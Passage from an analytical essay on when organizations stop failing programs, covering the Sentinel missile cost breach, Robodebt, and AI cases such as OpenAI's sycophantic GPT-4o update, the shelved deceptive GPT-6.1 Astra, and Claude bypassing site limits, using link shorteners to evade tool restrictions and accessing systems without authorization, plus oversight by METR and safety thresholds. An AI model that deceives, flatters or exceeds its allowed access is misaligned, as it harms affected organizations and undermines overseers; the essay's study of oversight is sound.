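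|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | $118 million | $78 billion |
| Notice to Congress, January 2024 | $162 million | About $107 billion |
| Review, July 2024, modified program | About $214 million | $141 billion |
| Review, July 2024, unmodified program | About $243 million | Nearly $160 billion |

(The approximate figures multiply or divide by 659 missiles and assume that all the estimates use comparable dollars.)

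If those assumptions hold, the review's cost estimate was about $34 billion higher than the one the Air Force had disclosed six months earlier. Without the law, Congress might have learned of the increase much later.

In July 2024 the department announced that Sentinel "met the statutory criteria to continue," meaning all five points. It had already made its case on the two most important. It regards land-based missiles as an essential complement to submarines and bombers, and a 2022 policy review had concluded that any alternative to Sentinel "would increase risk and cost." Air Force officials also said in January 2024 that they saw no "viable" way to extend the Minuteman III's life for the long term.

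Later events make that last argument less convincing. Because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to a GAO report quoted by Defense One (2026). Keeping the old missile that long is risky because some of its parts are becoming hard to replace. But if it can last until 2050, the department could perhaps have postponed a replacement while it worked out a cheaper one.

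The certification did lead to substantial changes. The department withdrew Sentinel's approval for engineering development and began to restructure the program. The overrun came mainly from ground construction, not the missile, so the Air Force reconsidered its plan to reuse the 450 Minuteman silos. In spring 2025 it decided that building new ones would be cheaper. Up to 120 could be on land it doesn't yet own, as Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*. The Army Corps of Engineers will reportedly take over some of the work from Northrop Grumman.

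In early 2026, two years after the breach, GAO found that the Air Force still needed to finish designing the launch facility and draw up a master schedule. Military Times (2026) reported that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force aimed to regain approval by the end of 2026 and have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s. Approval was still pending on December 5, 2026, but an official described it as near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

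In the meantime, Northrop Grumman kept producing rocket motors and building a prototype silo, and the department requested another $4.6 billion for the program for 2027. Sentinel's sunk costs are growing before anyone has approved its new plan, which could make the program harder to stop if the new estimate is worse again.

Continuing Sentinel is not necessarily escalation. In 2024, most of the cost was still to come, so sunk costs were a small part of the decision. Whether it is escalation depends on the value of land-based missiles, which a cost limit cannot settle. Some analysts consider the missiles redundant because submarines are so hard to attack, while supporters value how quickly the missiles can respond.

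### A limit that its owner can waive

Critics mainly object that the department judges its own programs. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a fact sheet, objects that the secretary can reinstate a program no matter how far it is over budget or behind schedule. The secretary doesn't need anyone outside the department to agree, and the official who checks the new cost estimate also works there.

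However, the secretary's position differs somewhat from that of a manager defending a pet project. Many secretaries inherit the programs they have to judge, and they are also responsible for all the other programs. Having to name the programs that will lose money makes them consider the best alternative use of the funds. A secretary can still avoid a painful choice by asking Congress for a larger budget.

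The required analysis of causes also makes convenient explanations harder to defend. The department attributed the breach of its DDG-1000 destroyer program to a cut in the order from ten ships to three, not to poor performance. The analysis showed that the program had also depended on ten new technologies, four of which were immature at the start. Managers of the Apache Block III helicopter program blamed its breach on the addition of 56 newly built aircraft. According to independent estimates, the program would have been in critical breach even without them.

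In practice, the law compels a review that brings out bad news and forces changes, but a breach alone rarely ends a program. Its other main weakness is that reviews start late. Costs have to rise a long way first, and almost 40 percent of the breaches that GAO counted came after a decision to begin production, when managers had fewer ways to restructure. GAO suggested also tracking development costs, which change earlier and don't depend on the size of the order. When it applied the same thresholds to those costs in 2009, it identified 13 more programs in trouble, nine of them at the critical level.

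Congress could also take the waiver away from the secretary and require its own vote before a program in critical breach continues. That might have made little difference for Sentinel, because Congress has required the Air Force since the defense act for 2017 to keep at least 400 land-based missiles on alert.

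## AI systems that were stopped, held back or kept running

Many AI projects have no equivalent of a weapons program's written cost limit, which somebody must openly waive. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) surveyed people who work on AI systems, and few described any formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system.

Most publicly documented decisions to stop an AI system were improvised. Useful points of comparison are whether a limit was set beforehand, who judged the system, how long it ran after the first warning, and whether the stop lasted. A long delay counts as escalation only if the people in charge knew about the warnings and discounted them.

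### Robodebt

The Australian government scheme popularly known as Robodebt used automated checks to claim back welfare payments. It involved no machine learning, and its central calculation was a simple division. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each two-week period, but tax records gave only annual income, so the system spread each person's income evenly over the year.

Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in a job that lasted six months and lawfully claimed benefits for the other six. Dividing that income by the 26 fortnights in a year makes it look as though the person earned A$1,000 in each one, including those without work. The government then claimed a debt unless the person could disprove the figures, often with payslips that were years old.

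The limit in this case was the law, which tied benefits to what people actually earned in each period. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that officials knew from the start that the scheme conflicted with this law (summarized in Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Government lawyers had raised the problem in late 2014, before the scheme began. An outside law firm reached the same conclusion in 2018, in an opinion that the department left in draft. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019, about five years after the first warning, when it faced a court case that it then conceded. *Crude and cruel* (The Daily Aus, 2023) reports that the government had by then unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion.

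The Royal Commission examined the roles of the lawyers involved, an appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. Tribunal members ruled in favor of individuals who challenged their debts, but each ruling settled only one person's case, so the department could accept the loss and keep sending the same notices to everyone else.

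Sunk costs probably explain little of this, because the software was cheap compared with the money at stake. The government had counted the expected repayments as savings in its budget, so stopping would have left a gap. It would also have meant refunding the money already collected, which grew every year. The government eventually agreed to refund about A$720 million. Unlike a sunk cost, the refunds were a future expense, which officials could postpone for as long as they avoided admitting their mistakes.

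Robodebt is a case of escalation, since officials carried on despite clear warnings. But participants in the valve experiment sincerely misjudged a failing product, whereas the head of the commission accused Australian officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. A plan to think carefully about bad news won't help if somebody hides it from the people who need it. Handover didn't help much either. The responsible ministers changed several times between 2015 and 2019, and the scheme survived most of those changes.

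### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

OpenAI stopped a much more widely used system in a few days. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

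The company's second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the update with people using the existing version, those with the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model thought that its behavior "felt" slightly off.

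None of these testers explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Management therefore had to choose between favorable numbers and the testers' vague unease. It chose to rely on the numbers, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call."

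The favorable A/B test results were almost no evidence of whether the model was too flattering, because flattery itself would improve the results. The test relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how much they used the model. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on ratings of that kind, which it believes helped to make the model more agreeable.

An invented example shows how useful the testers' doubts could have been. Suppose that 10 in every 100 updates have a serious behavioral fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 6 of those 10 and about 18 of the 90 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 25 percent chance of being faulty (6 out of 24). Good A/B results don't lower that chance if flattering updates do at least as well in A/B tests as sound ones. Holding back all 24 would delay 18 sound updates to catch 6 faulty ones, which could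 easily be worthwhile if a delay lasts a few weeks and the fault would reach hundreds of millions of people.

After the launch, OpenAI moved quickly:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was behaving badly, and changed its standing instructions that night |
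| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

This hardly counts as escalation. Managers knew about the testers' doubts and discounted them, but the evidence before the launch was mixed, and they withdrew the update once the evidence turned clearly against it. Withdrawal was also easy because the previous version still existed and worked, so users lost very little. A product manager whose factory has already retooled for a new valve can't go back so easily.

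OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up) as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against a model is testers' judgment. This gives testers' concerns more weight, but OpenAI still decides whether they justify blocking a launch.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI later made the opposite decision. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

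The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions when pursuing a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had expected a major improvement in work done without human help. Deception would be hardest to notice in that kind of work, so the expected improvement made the model's faults more serious.

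This is some evidence that a company can abandon an expensive project shortly before launch. OpenAI didn't let the sunk cost of training decide the matter. But several things made the decision easier than stopping an AI system already in use. No customer depended on the model yet. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month, so it still had a strong product to sell. The warning also came from the company's own tests, before anyone outside could have been harmed.

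OpenAI's "bar" was a preset limit only if the company fixed it before seeing the results. Managers who define a standard afterward can make it stricter or looser. One well-publicized failure also doesn't show how many other models narrowly passed. It is hard to tell whether the decision was a false stop, because people outside the company can't use the model.

The stop was also short in practice. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra shelved but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the new model fixed the old one's faults, the decision delayed OpenAI by about a month and worked much like a suspension followed by a review.

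Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model and for earlier pauses in developing other models over similar concerns, but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The people at OpenAI who judged the model work for the organization that would have profited from it. They stopped it this time, but the arrangement depends on them continuing to stop such models when a competitor is ahead.

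### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, suspended live web access in all internal evaluations of its AI model, Claude, in October 2026. The company had found that Claude was taking unintended actions on real websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact."

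In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The site marked the tip as spam. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Other incidents took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on July 30. The search missed the fourth, from January. Staff came across the missing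 transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, roughly 2 percent, and Claude reviewed these for signs of trouble. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The August discovery resembles the case of the loan officers in Argentina, who reported bad loans when they expected a successor to check their work. In both cases, preparing for someone else to look at the records brought a problem to light. The mechanism is different, though, because nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff had been hiding the fourth incident.

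About ten weeks passed between the July announcement and the October report. By July, Anthropic knew that a model under test had broken into real systems. Those tests should never have had internet access, so the obvious remedy was to correct the configuration, though a critic could argue that the company should have cut off web access then. The October cases also involved behavior that Anthropic considered much less severe. The delays seem to have come mainly from failing to notice the incidents, and managers can't discount a warning that nobody has seen, so on this record the case is one of slow detection and not of escalation.

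The suspension may also delay the discovery of some faults until after release. Developers test models on the live internet partly because customers will use them there, and a model may behave differently on a copy of a website. It would therefore be useful to know what evidence Anthropic would require before restoring access.

### A stop imposed by the government

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Neither Anthropic nor anyone it had appointed made the decision. The models returned 19 days later, on July 1, as Lawfare (2026) recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

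No clear limit seems to have existed beforehand. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before their release, and it stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. The Lawfare analysis argues that the result was still a licensing system in practice.

The action shows that an outsider with legal power can halt an AI deployment whatever its developer thinks, but not that the outsider judged well. The 19-day withdrawal might have been a mistaken stop that officials corrected, or a justified one that ended once the developer had dealt with the problem. Telling which it was would require knowing what the government had found and what changed before July 1. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information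 (2026).

Outside judges also face different incentives. An official who leaves a dangerous model in use may be blamed for an accident, but an unnecessary withdrawal mostly hurts customers and the developer. Officials would therefore tend to order more unnecessary withdrawals, much as new bank executives in India cut lending across the board. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and set a date for reconsidering the decision would limit the damage.

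### Why organizations abandon algorithms

Famous cases may be unusual, so several researchers have collected larger sets of cases. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place and were still using the other 16.

The campaigns tended to follow a similar course, although the steps often overlapped or repeated. Critics learned that a system existed or was doing harm, gathered evidence, and publicized it until the owner responded. The owner then decided whether to repair the system, abandon it or change nothing. Many owners tried to repair the system first.

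Some owners at first disputed the evidence against their systems. When a user posted that a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association had given harmful advice, a vice president of the association accused the user of lying, then retracted the accusation after a public outcry. The association later dropped the chatbot. Owners were less likely to abandon a system when they handled complaints about it in private. Publicity seems to matter a great deal, which is harder to explain if organizations stop failing systems because they have weighed the evidence.

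Oregon's human services department, for example, had spent four years piloting software that predicted child maltreatment. Two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story, the department decided to stop using it. In Arkansas, people with disabilities lost hours of home care because of a new algorithm, and nobody in the state government could explain why. State officials resisted calls to drop the algorithm, and ending its use took about three years and a court ruling. Their resistance resembles that of officials in Robodebt, but resistance alone doesn't show that they believed the critics were right.

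Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Stops ordered by courts or regulators took much longer, often years, and lawyers for people in a similar case in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on it. Owners who are willing to stop do so early, so the cases that reach court mainly involve owners who refuse. The longer times therefore don't show that legal action is a slow way to stop a given system.

Johnson and colleagues also found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that officials used to make decisions about other people. A chatbot's users can see what it does, complain and leave, whereas someone whose benefits an algorithm has cut may not know the algorithm exists. Stand-alone products were also easier to abandon. By contrast, when courts ruled against algorithms that allocated care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. The GPT-4o update and Robodebt fit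 this pattern closely. OpenAI could restore an earlier version in a day, while the Australian government had built its debt collection and its budget around income averaging.

Such comparisons are suggestive at best, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favors well-publicized campaigns. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) has a more serious selection problem, because all 61 government systems it covers had been paused, cancelled or banned. Thirty-one of these were already in use. Critical media coverage preceded the end of 17 of the 31, and a government review or legal challenge contributed to the end of 18. Without a comparison group of troubled systems that were kept running, nobody can tell whether press coverage made a difference.

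Public cases also give a distorted idea of why organizations stop. Chappidi and Singh compared 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents with 17 that practitioners described in their survey. (The figures for the public cases are approximate, and a system could have several reasons.)

| Reason for abandoning the system | Public cases | Survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or privacy | 90% | 18% |
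| Feedback or protest from people affected, staff or others | 50% | 47% |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 40% | 6% |
| Technical problems in development or performance | 25% | 82% |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4% | 53% |

About 85 percent of the public cases ended after the system was in use, while most of the abandoned survey cases ended earlier. So it may usually take a scandal to stop a system that is already running, while ordinary failures of cost and performance end many others before the public hears of them. The exact percentages are unreliable because there are only 17 survey cases, but the difference between the two groups is large.

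Five of those 17 systems went ahead even though the practitioners thought their organizations should have stopped them. One practitioner had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first." These five cases are the closest to escalation in the survey, but each rests on one person's opinion, and the organization might have had good reasons that the practitioner didn't see.

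Many stops are temporary or partial. Chappidi and Singh excluded some apparent abandonments because the systems had come back into use. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later operated them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Practitioners also expected their organizations to revisit abandoned projects when they had more time or staff.

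Vendors have their own reasons to keep a product in use. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur, the company behind it changed its name to Geolitica. It had contracts with dozens of other US cities, and the public hadn't known about some of those contracts. A vendor doesn't have to tell its other customers why one of them stopped using a product.

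Stopping a system also doesn't undo the decisions it has influenced. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners never revisited those decisions. Employers did not reread the résumés that their software had rejected, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Australia's refunds are an exception, as is the Dutch government's payment of €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefits fraud. An organization that expects to pay such compensation has a reason to stop early, before the bill grows, but a large bill also gives it a reason to keep denying that anything is wrong.

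## Which tactics could be used to halt an AI deployment

Most of the organizations that halted an AI system had to improvise. An organization that plans ahead could use the four tactics that banks and clinical trials use, but an AI deployment may not meet the conditions under which those tactics worked. For instance, a preset limit only works if there is something staff can count, and a new decision-maker needs to see the evidence directly.

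### An error limit for a running service

Suppose a benefits agency plans to use an AI service to handle 5,000 cases a week. The service normally makes about 10 harmful errors a week, such as wrongly refusing a payment. If something goes wrong with it, the average rises to 25. Before launch, the agency wants to set the weekly number of errors at which it will switch the service off.

The weekly error count varies by chance. If errors occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, so the agency can calculate how likely the count is to exceed each limit.

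| Errors in a week that trigger a stop | Chance of at least one false stop in a normal year | Share of bad weeks caught |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 53% | 94% |
| 21 or more | 8% | 81% |

A normal week has only a 1.4 percent chance of reaching 18 errors, but the agency checks 52 times a year, and each check adds to the risk of a false alarm, as repeated checks do in clinical trials.

The higher limit does less harm than a reader might conclude from the last column, because a broken service usually stays broken and the agency gets another chance to catch it the following week. On average, the agency would take 1.06 weeks to catch the fault with a limit of 18 and 1.23 weeks with a limit of 21. A broken service makes 15 more errors a week than a sound one, so the delay adds only two or three harmful errors per breakdown.

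False stops can also do harm. Suppose staff take over for a week after each stop and, because they are rushed, make 20 harmful errors where a working service would have made 10. The agency can expect about 0.74 false stops a year with the lower limit and 0.08 with the higher one, so the lower limit adds between six and seven errors a year. It is worth using only if the service breaks down about three times a year or more.

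These figures assume that the agency finds every error. If staff find only half of them, they will record an average of 12.5 errors a week for a broken service, and a limit of 21 will catch about 2 percent of bad weeks. A team can stay under the limit without falsifying anything by investigating fewer complaints, much as some loan officers avoided intervention by not downgrading their borrowers.

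AI developers with large safety teams can still miss problems for months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of a 186-page document, Anthropic did not notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models, for eleven months.

The agency could have people outside the team check a random sample of cases, but the sample has to be large. If they checked 500 cases a week, they would find one harmful error in a normal week and two or three in a bad one, which is too small a difference to act on. Over four weeks the difference would be clearer, about 4 errors compared with about 10, but the agency would find out much later.

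### A service that slowly gets worse

A service can also deteriorate gradually, perhaps because the people applying for benefits change while the system stays the same. If the agency sets an alarm for any quarter in which errors rise 50 percent above the previous quarter, the alarm will not go off when errors grow by 20 percent a quarter.

| Quarters since launch | Harmful errors per week | Rise over previous quarter | Rise since launch |
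|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 14.4 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20% | 73% |
| 5 | 24.9 | 20% | 149% |
| 8 | 43.0 | 20% | 330% |

Errors more than quadruple in two years, but the alarm never sounds. An alarm set to sound when errors rise 50 percent above their level at launch would sound in the third quarter. US weapons programs once avoided their cost limits in the same way, by resetting the baseline after each cost increase.

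The agency may have a good reason to update its comparison. For example, if it doubles the number of cases, an equally accurate service will make twice as many errors. The agency could therefore set one limit on the error rate, to detect a decline in accuracy, and another on the total number of errors, to cap the harm.

### Limits that AI developers set for themselves

The companies that build the most capable models have adopted preset limits based on what a model can do. In their safety frameworks, they define capability thresholds, such as the ability to give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

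Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

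Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. The company can release a model that reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels" only after an internal body accepts a written case that the risk is tolerable. The September version added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the reviews to some large internal deployments.

Anthropic originally made the firmest promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the third version, from 2026, does not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who says the new policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that a second, weaker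 compliance framework places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility. His argument has some merit, because people who wrote a threshold in 2023 were guessing about systems that didn't exist yet, and a badly placed threshold would cause unnecessary stops. But a company that keeps the flexibility also decides when to use it. The currency traders who moved their loss limits mostly did so to stay in losing positions.

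A company's leaders can impose these limits on a product team, but the company has only stated such limits for itself. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." That commitment sounds sincere, but it sets no specific threshold, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the limit had been reached.

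### When nobody can agree whether the limit has been reached

In the fall of 2026, or perhaps earlier, Anthropic reached one of its thresholds, which is that AI assistance doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10 in which the company declared the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document dated November 9 and published with Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

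Zinner points out that both can be true, because one document is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

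The threshold is hard to apply partly because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's researchers would have progressed without AI. To judge whether AI has doubled the pace of research, Anthropic has to estimate that speed for a period when it also bought more computing power and hired more people.

The usual tests have also become less useful, which makes a model's capabilities harder to measure than a product's market share. The ai.rud.is post reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models score so near the maximum that the tests can't distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

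Anthropic used its judgment cautiously when it declared the threshold met before any one model had clearly crossed it. People who were escalating their commitment would be expected to delay declaring it. Still, if competent people can disagree about whether a threshold was crossed in July, was crossed in November or hasn't been crossed yet, it can't trigger an automatic stop and works more like a date for a review.

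Developers also revise thresholds as they learn more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, both updated since the previous report in February. A revision might correct a poorly written threshold or loosen an inconvenient one. Outsiders could more easily tell which if developers assessed the same model under both the old and new thresholds.

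Anthropic already does something similar for its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives each former goal with its original wording and target date. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its reward program. The company recorded the goal as complete in October, nearly three months early. Because the original wording is public, anyone can check whether the company met the original goal or an easier one.

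### What METR saw, and what it could not decide

A developer that can't rely on its own judgment could let someone else decide. METR's work at Anthropic is the nearest thing to this so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's first review of the August report, examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

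The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the changes after its feedback were minor.

They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

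They could not settle whether Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The answer greatly affects how reassuring a finding of low risk should be. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high, and that the methods produce a finding of "low" 95 percent of the time when the risk is low. If they also produce that finding 60 percent of the time when the risk is high, a finding of "low" reduces the chance that the risk is high only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. If they do so only 10 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 1 percent.

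The reviewers' reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, that reason no longer applies once a successor can do more. So a developer that relies on such a verdict should name the capabilities that would invalidate it and ask for a new review when a model acquires them.

The arrangement was weaker than a clinical trial's monitoring committee because the reviewers saw only what the company had written. They were in the same position as a new manager who relies on the old manager's handover report.

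Anthropic has since given METR more access. According to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*), six METR staff could use internal tools and systems from October 15 almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential facts from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's reading of material they can't see, which is still better than having to trust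 only Anthropic's reading.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The post came out before the new terms, but Anthropic can still take back that authority under them.

The small experiments on successors who identified with a predecessor give the objection about ties some support, but METR's willingness to call the report inadequate counts against it. The objection about authority is stronger. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop it, so METR's role is closer to monitoring than to taking over the decision. Kirby and Davis found that monitoring made escalation less likely, which is a reason to expect some benefit from METR's role.

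### A wait before the next model

Amodei's essay of November 2026, as summarized in Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), outlines a law that would require testing by the government or licensed third parties, who could block both a model's release and its training. Developers would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days.

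Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can drop them.

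The best feature of the wait is that it begins when training ends. Like a new card in the poker experiments, that trigger doesn't depend on anyone admitting that something has gone wrong.

The length of testing determines how much the testers can find. Suppose they have the same chance of finding a given serious fault on each day of testing. The table compares a fault that takes 30 days to find on average with one that takes 180.

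| Length of wait | Chance of finding the easier fault | Chance of finding the harder fault |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37% | 7% |
| 60 days | 86% | 28% |
| 90 days | 95% | 39% |

Anthropic took months to notice some of Claude's earlier incidents. Nobody had been searching for them, so a dedicated team should be faster, but two weeks still looks short for finding anything subtle.

The longer the wait, the less time the developer has to use its newest model for capability research. If it finishes a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait prevents that use about 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait prevents it 75 percent of the time.

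The phrase "significantly more capable" could create a loophole. Suppose the law defined it as a 30 percent improvement over the previous model on some agreed measure. A developer could release four models, each 20 percent better than the last, and double its capabilities without having to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait.

A more basic problem with the voluntary version is that a wait, unlike a review point, can end without anyone making a decision. Anthropic could fix this by keeping the model out of capability research until a named person has read the test results and approved its use.

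*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been received unfavorably outside Anthropic. After Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asked why the AI industry should regulate itself, especially when the company in the lead was suggesting it. This is a good objection to voluntary waits. It is a weaker objection to a law that somebody else would enforce, although a leading company could still try to shape the details in its favor. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

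### What process accountability could add

The evidence that process accountability reduces escalation is weak because careful attempts to repeat the 1992 result failed. An organization should not rely on this tactic to stop an AI deployment, but it might make the other tactics work better.

Anthropic's risk reports are a form of process accountability, because the company publishes its reasoning and invites METR to criticize it. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low." The process has led to better arguments and at least one conclusion less favorable to the company, but it has not yet been tested on a decision to stop, where it would matter most.

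People can write persuasive reasons for continuing almost anything, so those reasons should include predictions that evaluators can check later. Suppose the manager of the benefits service says every month that there is an 80 percent chance that errors will return to normal the following month. After five months, this has happened once. A manager whose forecasts were accurate would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time, so the agency can conclude that the forecasts are too optimistic without debating the reasons for each one. Nobody seems to have tested whether keeping such a record reduces escalation, but it takes little effort, and the next reviewer could at least use it to judge how far to trust the manager.

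### If language models do the monitoring

No human team can read every decision of a service that handles 5,000 cases a week, or hundreds of millions of transcripts, so developers use language models as monitors. Anthropic's August report describes automated monitoring of its internal use of AI and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Relying on these monitors makes it important to know whether a model can also become committed to a failing project.

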